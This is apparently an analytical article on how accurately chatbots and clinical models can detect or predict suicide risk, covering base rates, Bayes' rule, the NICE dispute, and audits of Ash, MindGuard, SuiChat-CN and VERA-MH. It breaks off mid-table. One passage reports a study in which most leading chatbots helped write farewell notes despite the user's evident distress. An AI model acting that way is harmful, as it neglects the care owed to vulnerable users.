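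If the response is so cheap and harmless that the service would accept 1,000 unnecessary uses, it doesn't need the model at all. It should offer the response to all 10,000 patients, because reaching the 38 people whom the model missed would take only about 250 unnecessary uses for each of them. So in this example, the model is useful only when the acceptable number lies between about 16 and 250. (This assumes that the response works equally well for everyone who would otherwise die by suicide.)

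Statisticians call this kind of comparison **net benefit**. It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with each false positive weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of a true positive.

Spittal and colleagues mostly discuss two extremes, intensive treatment for a few patients and basic aftercare for everyone, where a model like this adds little. Seyedsalehi and colleagues focus more on the options in between, where a model could help direct limited resources. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues' models had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one, but only at low risk thresholds, which suit mild responses such as more frequent follow-up.

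### The guideline dispute

In 2022 NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, advised clinicians not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. It advised them to focus instead on what the person needs and how to keep them safe. This advice covered people who had already self-harmed. In 2025, NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extended it to all mental health care, on the grounds that suicidal impulses can change within minutes.

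A low-risk group can account for most suicides simply because it is so large, even if the ratings identify patients at higher risk. In the veterans' study, about 55% of the deaths within 180 days came after discharges outside the top 5%, yet the suicide rate in the top 5% was about 16 times as high as in the rest. According to NHS England, staff rate 80% of patients who later die by suicide as low risk, which it also cites as proof that sorting patients by risk doesn't work. The 80% figure is a strong reason not to deny care to people rated as low risk, but it doesn't show that the ratings contain no information.

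Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, criticise the evidence behind NICE's advice because NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included only two studies. Both compared how well different kinds of staff predicted repeated self-harm, and neither tested a statistical model. NICE's committee relied mainly on its own experience and saw no need to recommend further research. By contrast, a 2024 guideline from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense treats screening with validated tools as an important part of routine care, but says research is still needed on whether prediction models reduce suicide.

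Seyedsalehi and Fazel also argue that many concerns about tools apply equally to current practice. If a clinic has 30 patients and ten urgent appointments, someone has to decide who gets them, and without a tool that person relies on their own judgement. Clinicians may also deny care to the wrong people, and nobody has shown whether tools would make this more or less common.

There is little evidence on how accurately clinicians themselves predict suicide. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide* (Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026) cites the largest study to compare clinicians with a structured assessment. The clinicians' AUC for suicide was 0.57, barely better than guessing, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.73. They may therefore have been worse than chance or about as good as some of the better models. Corke and colleagues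 found that clinicians predicted less accurately than machine learning, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Older rating scales are not a better alternative. According to the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used*, most scales predicted repeated self-harm no better than patients' own ratings of their risk, and some did considerably worse.

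NICE and Spittal and colleagues prefer that clinicians assess every patient's needs rather than predict who will go on to self-harm or die by suicide. That is reasonable in a hospital, where the patients who have self-harmed are already present and staff can talk to them. A chatbot company can give every user a kind reply and a helpline number, but it can't have a person assess hundreds of millions of users, so if it wants human review, it has to choose whom to review.

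### What carries over to chat logs

These accuracy figures don't carry over directly to a chatbot, partly because most of the studies followed patients, often psychiatric patients. In Lagerberg and colleagues' study of people who came to an Oxford hospital after self-harm, 0.7% died by suicide within a year, about 50 times the rate in the general US population. Even a model with an LR+ of 10 would have a PPV for suicide of only about 0.1% in a general population. Users who tell a chatbot that they want to die are at higher risk than the general population, but nobody knows how their risk compares with that of these patients.

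Clinical models rely on facts such as previous self-harm, a recent psychiatric admission, age and sex, and a chatbot company may know none of these about a given user. But chat logs might supply information that the clinical models lack. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their registers contain nothing about current suicidal thoughts, hopelessness or sudden stress, which people do discuss with chatbots.

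A large amount of data won't necessarily improve prediction. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found a median C index (which is read like an AUC) of 0.82 both for models with more candidate predictors than cases and for models with fewer. Yu and colleagues' final models use only 11 and 9 predictors. If chat logs do improve prediction, it will probably be because they contain a few facts that health records don't, such as a plan someone mentioned an hour ago.

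The veterans' model had a low PPV over its one-week horizon, which shows how few flags are likely to be correct over a short period, even among people who have just left a psychiatric ward. But the model used medical records, which can't show how someone feels tonight, so its result doesn't prove that a model reading tonight's messages would do equally badly.

The hardest difference to overcome between clinical data and chat histories is that chat histories lack a record of outcomes. Lagerberg and colleagues tested OxSATS, a Swedish model that estimates the one-year risk of suicide after self-harm, on 16,130 people at the Oxford hospital. It ranked them by risk nearly as well as it had ranked patients in Sweden, with a C index of 0.73 compared with 0.77. But it predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred, partly because suicide was less common among the Oxford patients. The researchers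 could detect this error and correct the model only because they had a record of the 106 people who died.

If a Swedish model can be wrong by a factor of two for English patients with the same problem, a model built on hospital records could be wrong by much more when applied to chat logs. Hospital records miss some self-harm, which *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* tries to find. A chatbot company usually has far less information than a hospital, so it would struggle to discover an error in the model's predictions, let alone correct it.

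## Why rare events produce many false alarms

If a chatbot company matched the accuracy of the hospital models on its own users, almost all of its flags for suicide would still be false positives, because so few users die by suicide in any one year. The company could calculate how often a flag would be right from the base rate, sensitivity and specificity, without running the system.

### Bayes' rule

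The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a theorem about how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Take N people, of whom a share p are cases. The system will flag N × p × sensitivity of the cases and N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) of the non-cases. Dividing the flagged cases by the flagged non-cases gives the odds that a flagged person is a case. N cancels out, which leaves:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × LR+

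If the base rate is p, the odds before the flag are p / (1 − p), and LR+ is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). The PPV is the odds after the flag divided by one plus those odds, so odds of 1 to 4 (0.25) give a PPV of 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. For rare events, the PPV is roughly the base rate times LR+, as long as the result is no more than a few percent.

Spittal and colleagues used the rule to calculate how hypothetical models would perform in different groups over one year:

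| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV if LR+ is 10 | PPV if LR+ is 20 | PPV if LR+ is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 29% | 51% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 58% | 78% |
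| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% | 79% | 91% |

The reviewed models had pooled positive likelihood ratios (LR+) just under 10, so few real models perform as well as the two right-hand columns assume. Reaching an LR+ of 20 or 50 usually requires a specificity of at least 97%, and a threshold that strict tends to miss most cases.

The 2% base rate for suicide after self-harm also looks high. The rate was 0.7% in the Oxford hospital where Lagerberg and colleagues tested OxSATS, and at that rate an LR+ of 10 gives a PPV of about 7% instead of 17%.

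### Predicting a death

The US suicide rate has changed little in recent years. It was 13.7 per 100,000 in 2024, according to KFF. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) gives 14.1 for 2023 and 14.2 for 2018. For 2025 there is only a provisional count, which *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) puts at 48,789 suicides, 35 fewer than in 2024, though late records may still raise it. This section uses a rate of about 14 per 100,000.

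Suppose a model screens one million users, 140 of whom will die by suicide within a year. With the pooled accuracy that Spittal and colleagues found for suicide (45% sensitivity and 95% specificity), it flags 63 of those 140 and misses 77. It also flags 5% of the other 999,860 users, or about 50,000 people. Of the roughly 50,060 people it flags, 63 will die by suicide within the year, a PPV of 0.13%.

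The odds form gives the same answer faster. The odds before a flag are 1 to 7,142 and the positive likelihood ratio (LR+) is 0.45 / 0.05 = 9, so the odds after a flag are about 1 to 794.

Raising the sensitivity would barely improve the PPV. If the model flagged all 140 people who died and its specificity stayed at 95%, the PPV would rise only to 0.28%. The PPV depends mainly on the number of false alarms. For half of the flags to be right at a sensitivity of 45%, the model could produce only 63 false alarms per million people, which means a specificity of about 99.994%.

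If the model predicts only one week ahead, the expected number of deaths per million users falls to 2.7. The model would flag about 1.2 of those people and the same 50,000 others, so roughly one flag in 41,000 would be correct. This assumes the model is as accurate over a week as over longer periods, which nobody has shown, since the shortest period Spittal and colleagues list is 30 days. Running the model every week would also give each user 52 chances a year of a false alarm.

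Even in high-risk groups, a larger share of alarms are false when a model predicts over a shorter period. According to Spittal and colleagues, 6.5% of people leaving a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. A model with an LR+ of 20 would have a PPV of 58% over the year but only 30% over the first four weeks, when a hospital would most want to use it.

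### Detecting expressed planning

A much smaller share of alarms would be false if the company looked for people who are talking about suicide now instead of trying to predict deaths. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

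OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% is at least the right order of magnitude. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* reports that 4.6 million US adults planned a suicide attempt in 2024, close to SAMHSA's 4.9 million for 2025, or 1.8% of adults. If each of those adults had talked about it to a chatbot in only one week of the year, the weekly share would be about 0.035%. OpenAI's figure is four times as high, which would fit if people who plan suicide typically bring it up in about four weeks of the year. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT's users are not a sample of US adults, and OpenAI counts signs of "potential" planning or intent, which is a looser definition than the survey's.

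Suppose a detector catches every one of these users and wrongly flags eight in every 1,000 of the others, a specificity of 99.2%. Its LR+ is 1 / 0.008 = 125. The odds are 1 to 666 before a flag and about 1 to 5.3 after it, which gives a PPV of about 16%. The same detector would have a PPV of about 56% in a group where 1% of users express planning. Such a group might be people who have already told the chatbot that they are severely depressed, though the 1% is an invented figure.

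Detecting expressed planning works much better than predicting a death within a week because expressed planning is more than 500 times as common and the detector's LR+ is 14 times as high. The LR+ is higher because the detector only has to recognise something that is already in the text.

But the calculation mixes two units. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users over a week, whereas a developer would more naturally measure specificity per conversation. If a user has ten harmless conversations in a week and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag would rise from 0.8% to 7.7%, and the PPV per user would drop from 16% to about 2%. But false flags cluster on the same people, so the PPV for such users probably lies between 2% and 16%.

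Among messages, the base rate is 0.05%, so a detector with the same accuracy would have a PPV of about 6%. This is lower than the 16% for users, even though OpenAI's definition for messages is broader, because people who are thinking about suicide also send many messages about other things.

The base rate is uncertain because OpenAI needs some kind of detector to estimate it. A detector with a specificity of 99.2% per user would flag about 0.95% of all users, more than six times OpenAI's estimate, and most of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI must have used a more specific method or corrected for the false positives, but it doesn't explain which in its post. If the true share of users were 0.075%, half the published figure, the PPV in the main example would fall from 16% to 9%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly, and that its estimates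 may also change materially as its methods improve.

In a footnote to the same post, OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity) and concludes: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. This is correct but understated, because a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 99.9% would still flag ten healthy people for every sick one. Expressed planning is 15 times as common as the disease in the example, so the problem is less extreme, but a detector would still need a specificity of about 99.85% per user before half of its flags were right. The post doesn't give the precision or recall of OpenAI's own system, so an outsider can't tell how many false alarms the company tolerates.

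### The same percentages at ChatGPT's size

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026. If 0.15% of them still express planning or intent, that is 1.8 million people a week. The detector with a specificity of 99.2% would flag all 1.8 million, plus about 9.6 million other users.

Reviewing 11.4 million flagged users a week, at five minutes each, would take about 24,000 people working full time. OpenAI describes the reviewers for its Trusted Contact feature as a small team. That is presumably enough because few users have set the feature up, or because the threshold for sending a case to a reviewer is much stricter, or both.

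At this scale, each tenth of a percentage point of specificity adds or removes about 1.2 million false alarms a week. If developers reported a specificity of "99%" without a decimal place, the true value could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, and the number of people wrongly flagged each week could range from 6 million to 18 million.

With a specificity of 95%, the model for predicting deaths would wrongly flag about 60 million people, more than six times as many as the detector.

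### How often a death follows in the same week

Even when someone really is expressing a suicide plan, death rarely follows within days. Nobody has published a count of such deaths among ChatGPT users, but a rough calculation gives an upper limit.

IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) reports the World Health Organization's estimates for 2021 of 727,000 deaths by suicide worldwide, a rate of 8.9 per 100,000 people. ChatGPT's weekly users make up roughly 15% of the world's population, so if they die by suicide at the world rate, about 2,050 of them do so in an average week. If all of those people had expressed planning or intent to ChatGPT in the week they died, they would make up 0.11%, or about one in 880, of the 1.8 million users who express it.

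The number of users doesn't affect this result, because it appears in both figures and cancels out. The ceiling does depend on these assumptions:

- ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the world rate. They may not, and the error could go in either direction. At the US rate of 14 per 100,000, the ceiling would be 0.18%.
- The world rate is accurate and hasn't changed since 2021. Of the 183 countries for which WHO made estimates, only 86 have death records good enough to use directly. If the true number of deaths were twice as high, the ceiling would double.
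- OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is correct and still holds. If the true share were half that, the ceiling would also double.
- Everyone who died had expressed planning or intent to ChatGPT that week. This is certainly false, and correcting it can only lower the figure.

The last assumption probably matters most. In the studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled, about 60% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal ideation when assessed. The rest may have told a doctor or a friend but not a chatbot. If one in ten of the users who died had expressed planning to ChatGPT that week, the figure would be about one in 8,800.

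McHugh and colleagues also found that people who had made plans or threats had 8.5 times the odds of suicide. If that ratio held within a single week, the figure would be much lower, with about one in 69,000 users who express planning dying by suicide that week. But the ratio comes from studies that followed people for years, and the risk is probably much higher just after someone describes a plan. The true figure is likely between one in 69,000 and one in 880.

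Suicide attempts are also a concern. WHO's *Suicide data* suggests that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it. If the timing and disclosure were the same as for deaths, the ceiling on the chance of an attempt in the same week would be at least 2%. In SAMHSA's survey, about 60 people in the US attempted suicide for every death, which would put the ceiling closer to 7%. Both ceilings are again calculated as if everyone disclosed a plan first, but they are high enough to make a prompt and caring reply worthwhile.

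At the upper limit for deaths, a user who expresses planning would have about 670 times the average user's risk of dying that week, but would still have a 99.9% chance of surviving.

### The "double whammy"

*The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) argues that rare outcomes make a prediction model hard to build and make even a well-built one look bad.

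Models that predict rare outcomes are difficult to build because they require large samples. If a risk factor doubles the risk of an outcome from 1% to 2% and half of the population has it, researchers need more than 5,000 people to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If only a tenth of the population has it, they need more than 14,000. Models usually test many risk factors, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten people with the outcome for each one. Fanshawe and Fazel cite a machine-learning study that examined 2,978 risk factors with only 222 people who had the outcome, when it needed almost 30,000 by that rule.

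Even a company with 1.2 billion users may not have solved this problem, because the rule is based on the number of recorded outcomes, which chat logs mostly lack. Medical databases do record outcomes, but Fanshawe and Fazel point out that the largest ones mostly hold broad facts about patients and rarely track how symptoms change from day to day.

More data can't fix the low PPV. For an outcome with a base rate of 1%, a model needs an LR+ of 11 to bring a flagged person's risk up to 10%, an LR+ of 33 to reach 25%, and an LR+ of 99 to reach 50%. Fanshawe and Fazel show the same thing with relative risk, which is the risk among flagged people divided by the risk among everyone else. If p is the base rate and S the sensitivity, then:

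relative risk = (PPV − p × S) / (p × (1 − S))

To reach a PPV of 50% with a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 45%, a model would need to flag people who have about 90 times the risk of everyone else. The required ratio would be at least 50 at any sensitivity. Medical researchers rarely find effects of that size, and the best machine-learning models for suicide may reach an odds ratio of about 12, according to the review by Corke and colleagues. For suicide deaths in the general population, which occur at a rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, even a PPV of 10% would require a relative risk of about 1,300 at the same 45% sensitivity.

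One way to reduce false alarms is to predict a more common outcome, such as self-harm or suicidal ideation. Fanshawe and Fazel worry that such predictions may not change what clinicians do, because most people with suicidal ideation do not die by suicide. This is less of a concern for a chatbot company, because a user who is planning suicide needs a good reply immediately, whether or not they would go on to die by suicide.

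### Why a low PPV doesn't settle the matter

Fanshawe and Fazel still see value in prediction. A low PPV is expected even from a good test when the outcome is rare, and they think critics have set an unrealistic standard. A model that raises a patient's estimated risk from 1% to between 5% and 10% gives a clinician new information. It may draw attention to problems that treatment can change, such as a patient having stopped taking medication. It may also prompt the clinician to write a safety plan with the patient, which costs little and has shown promise in reducing suicidal behaviour. However, Fanshawe and Fazel insist that nobody should use such a model alone to decide who gets treatment.

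Spittal and colleagues set a much higher threshold. They consider a prediction clinically useful only if it has an LR+ of at least 50 with a base rate of at least 6.5%, or an LR+ of at least 20 with a base rate of at least 16%. At those minimums, the PPV is nearly 80%. A service would need a far lower PPV to offer someone a phone call.

However, Fanshawe and Fazel's defence works much better for patients than for chatbot users in general. It assumes a starting risk of 1%, about 70 times the yearly rate in the US population. If a model with an LR+ of 9 flagged a typical user, their estimated risk of suicide within a year would rise from 0.014% to 0.13%, still much lower than the patient's starting risk. It is hard to think of anything a company should do for that user but not for everyone.

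The defence is much stronger for expressed planning, where a flag might raise the probability from 0.15% to 16%. A second check can raise it further, because Bayes' rule applies again with 16% as the starting point. If a human reviewer or a direct question to the user had an LR+ of 10, a second positive result would bring the probability to about 65%. The full increase depends on the two checks making independent mistakes. A reviewer who reads the same ambiguous message as the detector may well misread it the same way, whereas asking the user brings in new information.

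## Judging a single message or a single conversation

A detector can also do a second check itself by running two models one after the other. The best evidence on how this works with real users comes from Ash, a chatbot that the company Slingshot AI built for mental-health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes Ash's classifier and an audit of 20,000 conversations. Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot, and the company helped fund the research of a fifth.

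### A fast model, then a slow one

Ash's classifier handles a message in four steps:

1. A small, fast model turns the message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Messages with similar meanings get similar lists, so "I can't see the point of going on" ends up close to "I don't want to be alive" even though the wording is different.
2. From the embedding, the model estimates whether the message might concern suicide or self-harm. Slingshot tuned it to miss as little as possible, which means that it also flags many harmless messages.
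3. A slower language model checks each flagged message and tries to discard the false alarms, such as "this job is killing me".
4. If the language model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person. It also monitors Ash's replies more closely for five turns or until the session ends, whichever comes first.

The classifier works independently of the model that writes Ash's replies, so the banner can appear while Ash calmly continues a conversation about an attempt many years ago. Slingshot also trained the reply model to recognise risk and offer crisis resources itself.

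The second stage can only remove flags, because the language model receives only the messages that the first stage flagged. The whole classifier therefore can't be more sensitive than its first stage.

In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), Areias, Botelho and colleagues tested a similar two-stage design from Sword Health, where most of them work. The paper's supplement reports results on a public set of prompts that people had written to test safety filters. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged from 10% to 1.6%. Sensitivity barely fell, from 88.8% to 87.7%, so the LR+ rose from about 9 to 55.

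The second stage helped much less on Reddit posts about mental health. It reduced wrong flags only from 7.5% to 5.9% and raised the LR+ from about 12 to 15. This is probably because harmless posts about mental health look much more like dangerous ones, so both models make the same mistakes. A second stage may also help less at companies like Slingshot, whose users mostly write about their mental health.

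### The audit of 20,000 conversations

Slingshot randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from each of two months, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A separate language model checked every conversation four times for suicidal ideation or a risk of self-harm. When this model flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, two psychologists reviewed the conversation, and a third resolved any disagreement.

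| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Ash itself had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

The number of flags fell between the two months mainly because Slingshot changed the threshold. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to send a conversation for review, but this produced more false alarms than the psychologists could handle. In December, the judge had to flag a conversation at least three times. By that standard, the judge would have flagged 258 conversations in September.

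Slingshot also had the judge look for something narrower than suicidal ideation in the broad sense. It told the judge not to flag most users who had passive thoughts of death but firmly denied any intent and were engaging with help.

Ash had given crisis resources in its own replies in 77 of the 80 confirmed conversations that the classifier missed. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user mentioned "SH" ambiguously at the end of the session. In another, Ash persuaded the user to commit to contacting someone but gave no hotline. In the third, Ash talked through an urge to self-harm without offering resources, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away.

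Stamatis and colleagues report these three failures as a rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations the judge flagged, and MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) repeats the figure. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no risk, and 456 that they did not review because the classifier had already caught them. It is more informative to count only the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed. Ash failed to give crisis resources in three of them, or about 4%.

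### What six cases can show

To check for conversations involving risk that both the judge and the classifier had missed, clinicians read 600 of the 20,000 conversations, chosen at random, without knowing how either system had classified them. They found six that involved suicidal ideation or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The judge had flagged these six and five others, so its PPV was 54.5% (6 of 11). This figure applies to the judge used for the audit, not the classifier that triggers the banner. It would be lower on a general chatbot, where fewer conversations involve risk.

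The judge's sensitivity was 100%, but six cases are too few to tell an excellent judge from a mediocre one. A judge that catches 80% of cases in the long run will catch six out of six about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). One that catches only 54% will do so 2.5% of the time, which is why the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. The same method gives an interval for the PPV of about 23% to 83%.

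Stamatis and colleagues also estimate that Ash leaves risk unanswered in at most 0.5% of conversations. They use the rule of three: if something never happens in n trials, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n, here 3/600. But this is a share of all conversations, and only about 1% of them involved any risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash gave no crisis resources in half of the conversations where someone needed them. The 77 successes out of 80 make that many failures very unlikely, at least for the kinds of conversation the judge can recognise.

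The random sample can also be used to estimate how many risky conversations the classifier misses. If 1% of conversations involve risk, the 20,000 contained about 200 risky ones. The psychologists confirmed that the classifier missed 80 of these, so its miss rate was at least 40%. The true number of risky conversations could be from about 70 to 430, but even with 430 the classifier would have missed almost a fifth. On its own, it would be a weak safeguard. But Ash's replies usually made up for the classifier's misses, so its users are safer than the miss rate suggests.

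### Messages that mean nothing on their own

One Ash user had invented a code for talking about self-harm, in which shapes and symbols stood for things like suicidal thoughts and colours showed how serious they were. Black meant thinking about it intensely, and red meant being about to act. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but Ash interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources.

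Suppose one of those messages had been "it's red tonight", a code explained in an earlier message. Its embedding would be close to those of messages about the sky or a football team's shirt, so the first stage would ignore it and never pass it to the language model, which might have worked out its meaning. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because a threshold low enough to flag this message would flag almost everything. The danger is apparent only from the earlier message, so if that was in a different conversation, the detector would also need memory across conversations.

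Indirect language is a problem for other message-level classifiers too. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes an open-source classifier from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The classifier had near-perfect precision and recall on 1,200 synthetic examples, but its recall was about 0.89 on a smaller set of indirect and coded examples. The project lists better support for multi-turn conversations as future work.

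A partial solution is to judge one message at a time but give the classifier all the earlier messages in the conversation. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) describe classifiers like this that they built for Sword Health. They argue that general-purpose safety filters mostly detect sensitive topics, so the filters may mistake a user's past self-harm, or a friend's, for a current emergency and miss early or indirect signs of danger.

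To test the classifiers, psychologists played patients in 67 conversations with a chatbot, and other psychologists labelled each of the 1,134 user messages. Only 3.7% of the messages showed a risk of harm to the user or someone else, but 25.4% of the conversations contained at least one such message. The base rate is therefore about seven times as high for conversations as for messages. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.98, but the test included only about 40 risky messages.

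Areias and colleagues tested a two-stage system that uses this approach in its first stage. In 400 simulated conversations, the system caught 92% of those that psychologists considered risky, but only 57% of the individual risky messages. These figures also include harm to others. Much of the gap arose because the system often started flagging later than the psychologists did. Its first flag came on the same message as theirs in 55% of risky conversations, and on a later message in 35%.

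Even when more than one psychologist flagged a conversation, they picked the same message as the start of the risk only 61% of the time. The researchers counted a message as risky if any psychologist flagged it, so the earliest flag set the standard, and even a system as good as a typical psychologist would look late. It is therefore probably fairer to measure accuracy by conversation than by message. But timing still matters to the user, and the system was at least two messages late in a fifth of risky conversations.

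In this test the system never wrongly labelled a conversation as self-harm. But a few hundred simulated conversations can't rule out a false-positive rate of 1%, which would be far too high for a large chatbot.

### How much the surrounding messages help

*SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of context more directly. The researchers collected 258,228 messages from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. They searched for messages containing any of 3,508 words or phrases that might indicate risk, including slang and euphemisms, and added nearby messages from before and after each match. This produced 13,312 segments, averaging 19 messages each, from 1,406 users.

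Each segment belongs to one of six classes: no risk, depressive emotion, suicidal ideation, suicidal behaviour, a suicide attempt, or encouraging suicide and verbal aggression. In one segment, a user wrote alarmingly about dying, but a friend's reply showed that the user was only upset about losing a game. Real risk is also easy to miss, since 37.6% of the high-risk segments contained only implicit signals.

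Wang and colleagues tested more than 40 language models on the full segments and then on the suspicious message alone, giving the models a few labelled examples each time. They scored the models with F1, a single number that combines precision and recall, averaged over the six classes.

| Model | F1 with surrounding messages | F1 with one message |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
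| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 72.8 | 72.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 67.9 |

The median gain from context was only about three points, and seven of the 44 models did better without it. These results seem too weak to support Wang and colleagues' claim that context is essential. But after they trained seven of the 44 models further on this task, all seven did better with context, by about 3 to 9 points. The surrounding messages evidently contain useful information that many models don't use well without this training.

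Seeing more of the conversation helped most with the most urgent cases. The models could recognise most harmless segments from the first 30%, but they identified suicide attempts poorly until they had most of the conversation. A system that decides early and never updates its decision would therefore miss many of the people in greatest danger.

The exact scores probably won't carry over to chatbots. Nearly half of the segments were high-risk because they came from groups about suicide, and group chats have several people talking at once. The researchers also used 17 language models to label much of the data and dropped the 36% of those cases where the models didn't agree. This probably removed many of the hardest cases.

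Chatbots also fail to use context when they write replies. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 simulated conversations by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Most leading models were too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks even when the user's distress should have been apparent. The models had access to the relevant messages but responded mainly to the task.

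A model used only to detect risk may do better. Szoke (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested a language model on 100 complete conversations that clinicians had written for the purpose, with both subtle and obvious signs of risk. The model made no mistakes in identifying users who expressed thoughts of self-harm. However, only about 21 users did so, so its true sensitivity could be as low as 84%. Clinicians may also have written warning signs that are easier to find than those in real users' conversations.

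### Testing chatbots with simulated users

Audits like Slingshot's require real users' conversations and many hours of clinicians' time. VERA-MH is a cheaper, automated test from the mental-health company Spring Health. One language model plays a user who may be suicidal, the chatbot replies, and another language model judges whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of what an AI should do.

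*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared these judgements with clinicians' ratings. The researchers and the clinicians all worked for Spring Health. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The automated judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

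The judge seems to be about as consistent as one more clinician from the same company. With the judge counted as a fourth rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. Its agreement with the majority vote doesn't show that it was better than the clinicians, because a majority vote cancels out some individual errors and is easier to agree with than a single person.

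It was less dependable on the most serious failures. It caught 77% to 85% of the cases where the clinicians saw a high potential for harm, depending on which language model was the judge. The clinicians' own most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

Clinicians found the simulated users only moderately convincing, rating the realism of their communication 2.9 out of 5 on average. The researchers had instructed some users to be open about their thoughts and others to be guarded, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of openness only 37% of the time. VERA-MH may therefore be a poor test of how well a chatbot detects risk in guarded people, who are the hardest to help.

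According to the automated judge, in half of the conversations the chatbots should have asked clearly whether the user was suicidal or unsafe but didn't. This result is still useful to chatbot developers, who can fix the problem without storing any history.

### The case for stopping at one conversation

A company could judge each conversation separately, running its detector while the chat is open and deleting the results afterwards, so that it doesn't build up a record of anyone's mental health. It would still need to keep some conversations to measure the detector's errors, as Slingshot did, but it could sample these from users who have agreed to this. Those users may differ from others, so the measurements would be less reliable than an audit of everyone.

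A flag from one conversation is also much easier to check. A reviewer can read the whole exchange in a few minutes and see whether the worrying message was a joke, a song lyric or a plan. To check a score built from six months of messages, the reviewer might have to read them all. VERA-MH's rating form also identifies the first item that led to each bad rating, so a developer knows what to fix. A language model's stated reason for a flag may not be what caused it, but with a short transcript a person can at least judge whether the reason is good.

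Mistakes also do less lasting damage. If a detector misreads a novelist's draft on Monday, the error doesn't affect how the chatbot treats her on Tuesday, although her next chapter may trigger another false alarm. Slingshot partly limits even its auditing judge to a single session. The judge receives summaries of earlier sessions as background but must base each flag on the current one.

A single conversation may often be enough to judge urgent risk. Because a severe desire to die may last only an hour or two, the most relevant messages are likely to be in the current conversation. If those messages are ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user what they meant.

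But a system that keeps nothing from earlier chats loses correct information as well as mistakes. If the Ash user with the colour code opened a new chat and wrote only "red", the system could not interpret it.

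## How risk can be tracked across a user's conversations

To interpret "red" in a new chat, a system has to keep information from the old one. This could be a yes-or-no mark, a running total or a written note that explains the code. The system also needs a rule for turning this information into one judgement about the person.

| Rule | When it raises an alert | What the company stores |
|---|---|---|
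| Any flag | The detector has flagged at least one conversation | A yes-or-no mark |
| Weekly count | The detector has flagged several conversations within seven days | The dates of recent flags |
| Decaying sum | Past scores, shrinking with age, add up to more than a limit | One number and the date of its last update |
| Cumulative-sum test | Scores have stayed above the person's own normal level for long enough | The person's normal level and spread, and a running total |
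| Learned sequence model | A trained model's risk estimate exceeds a threshold | A list of numbers that only the model can use |
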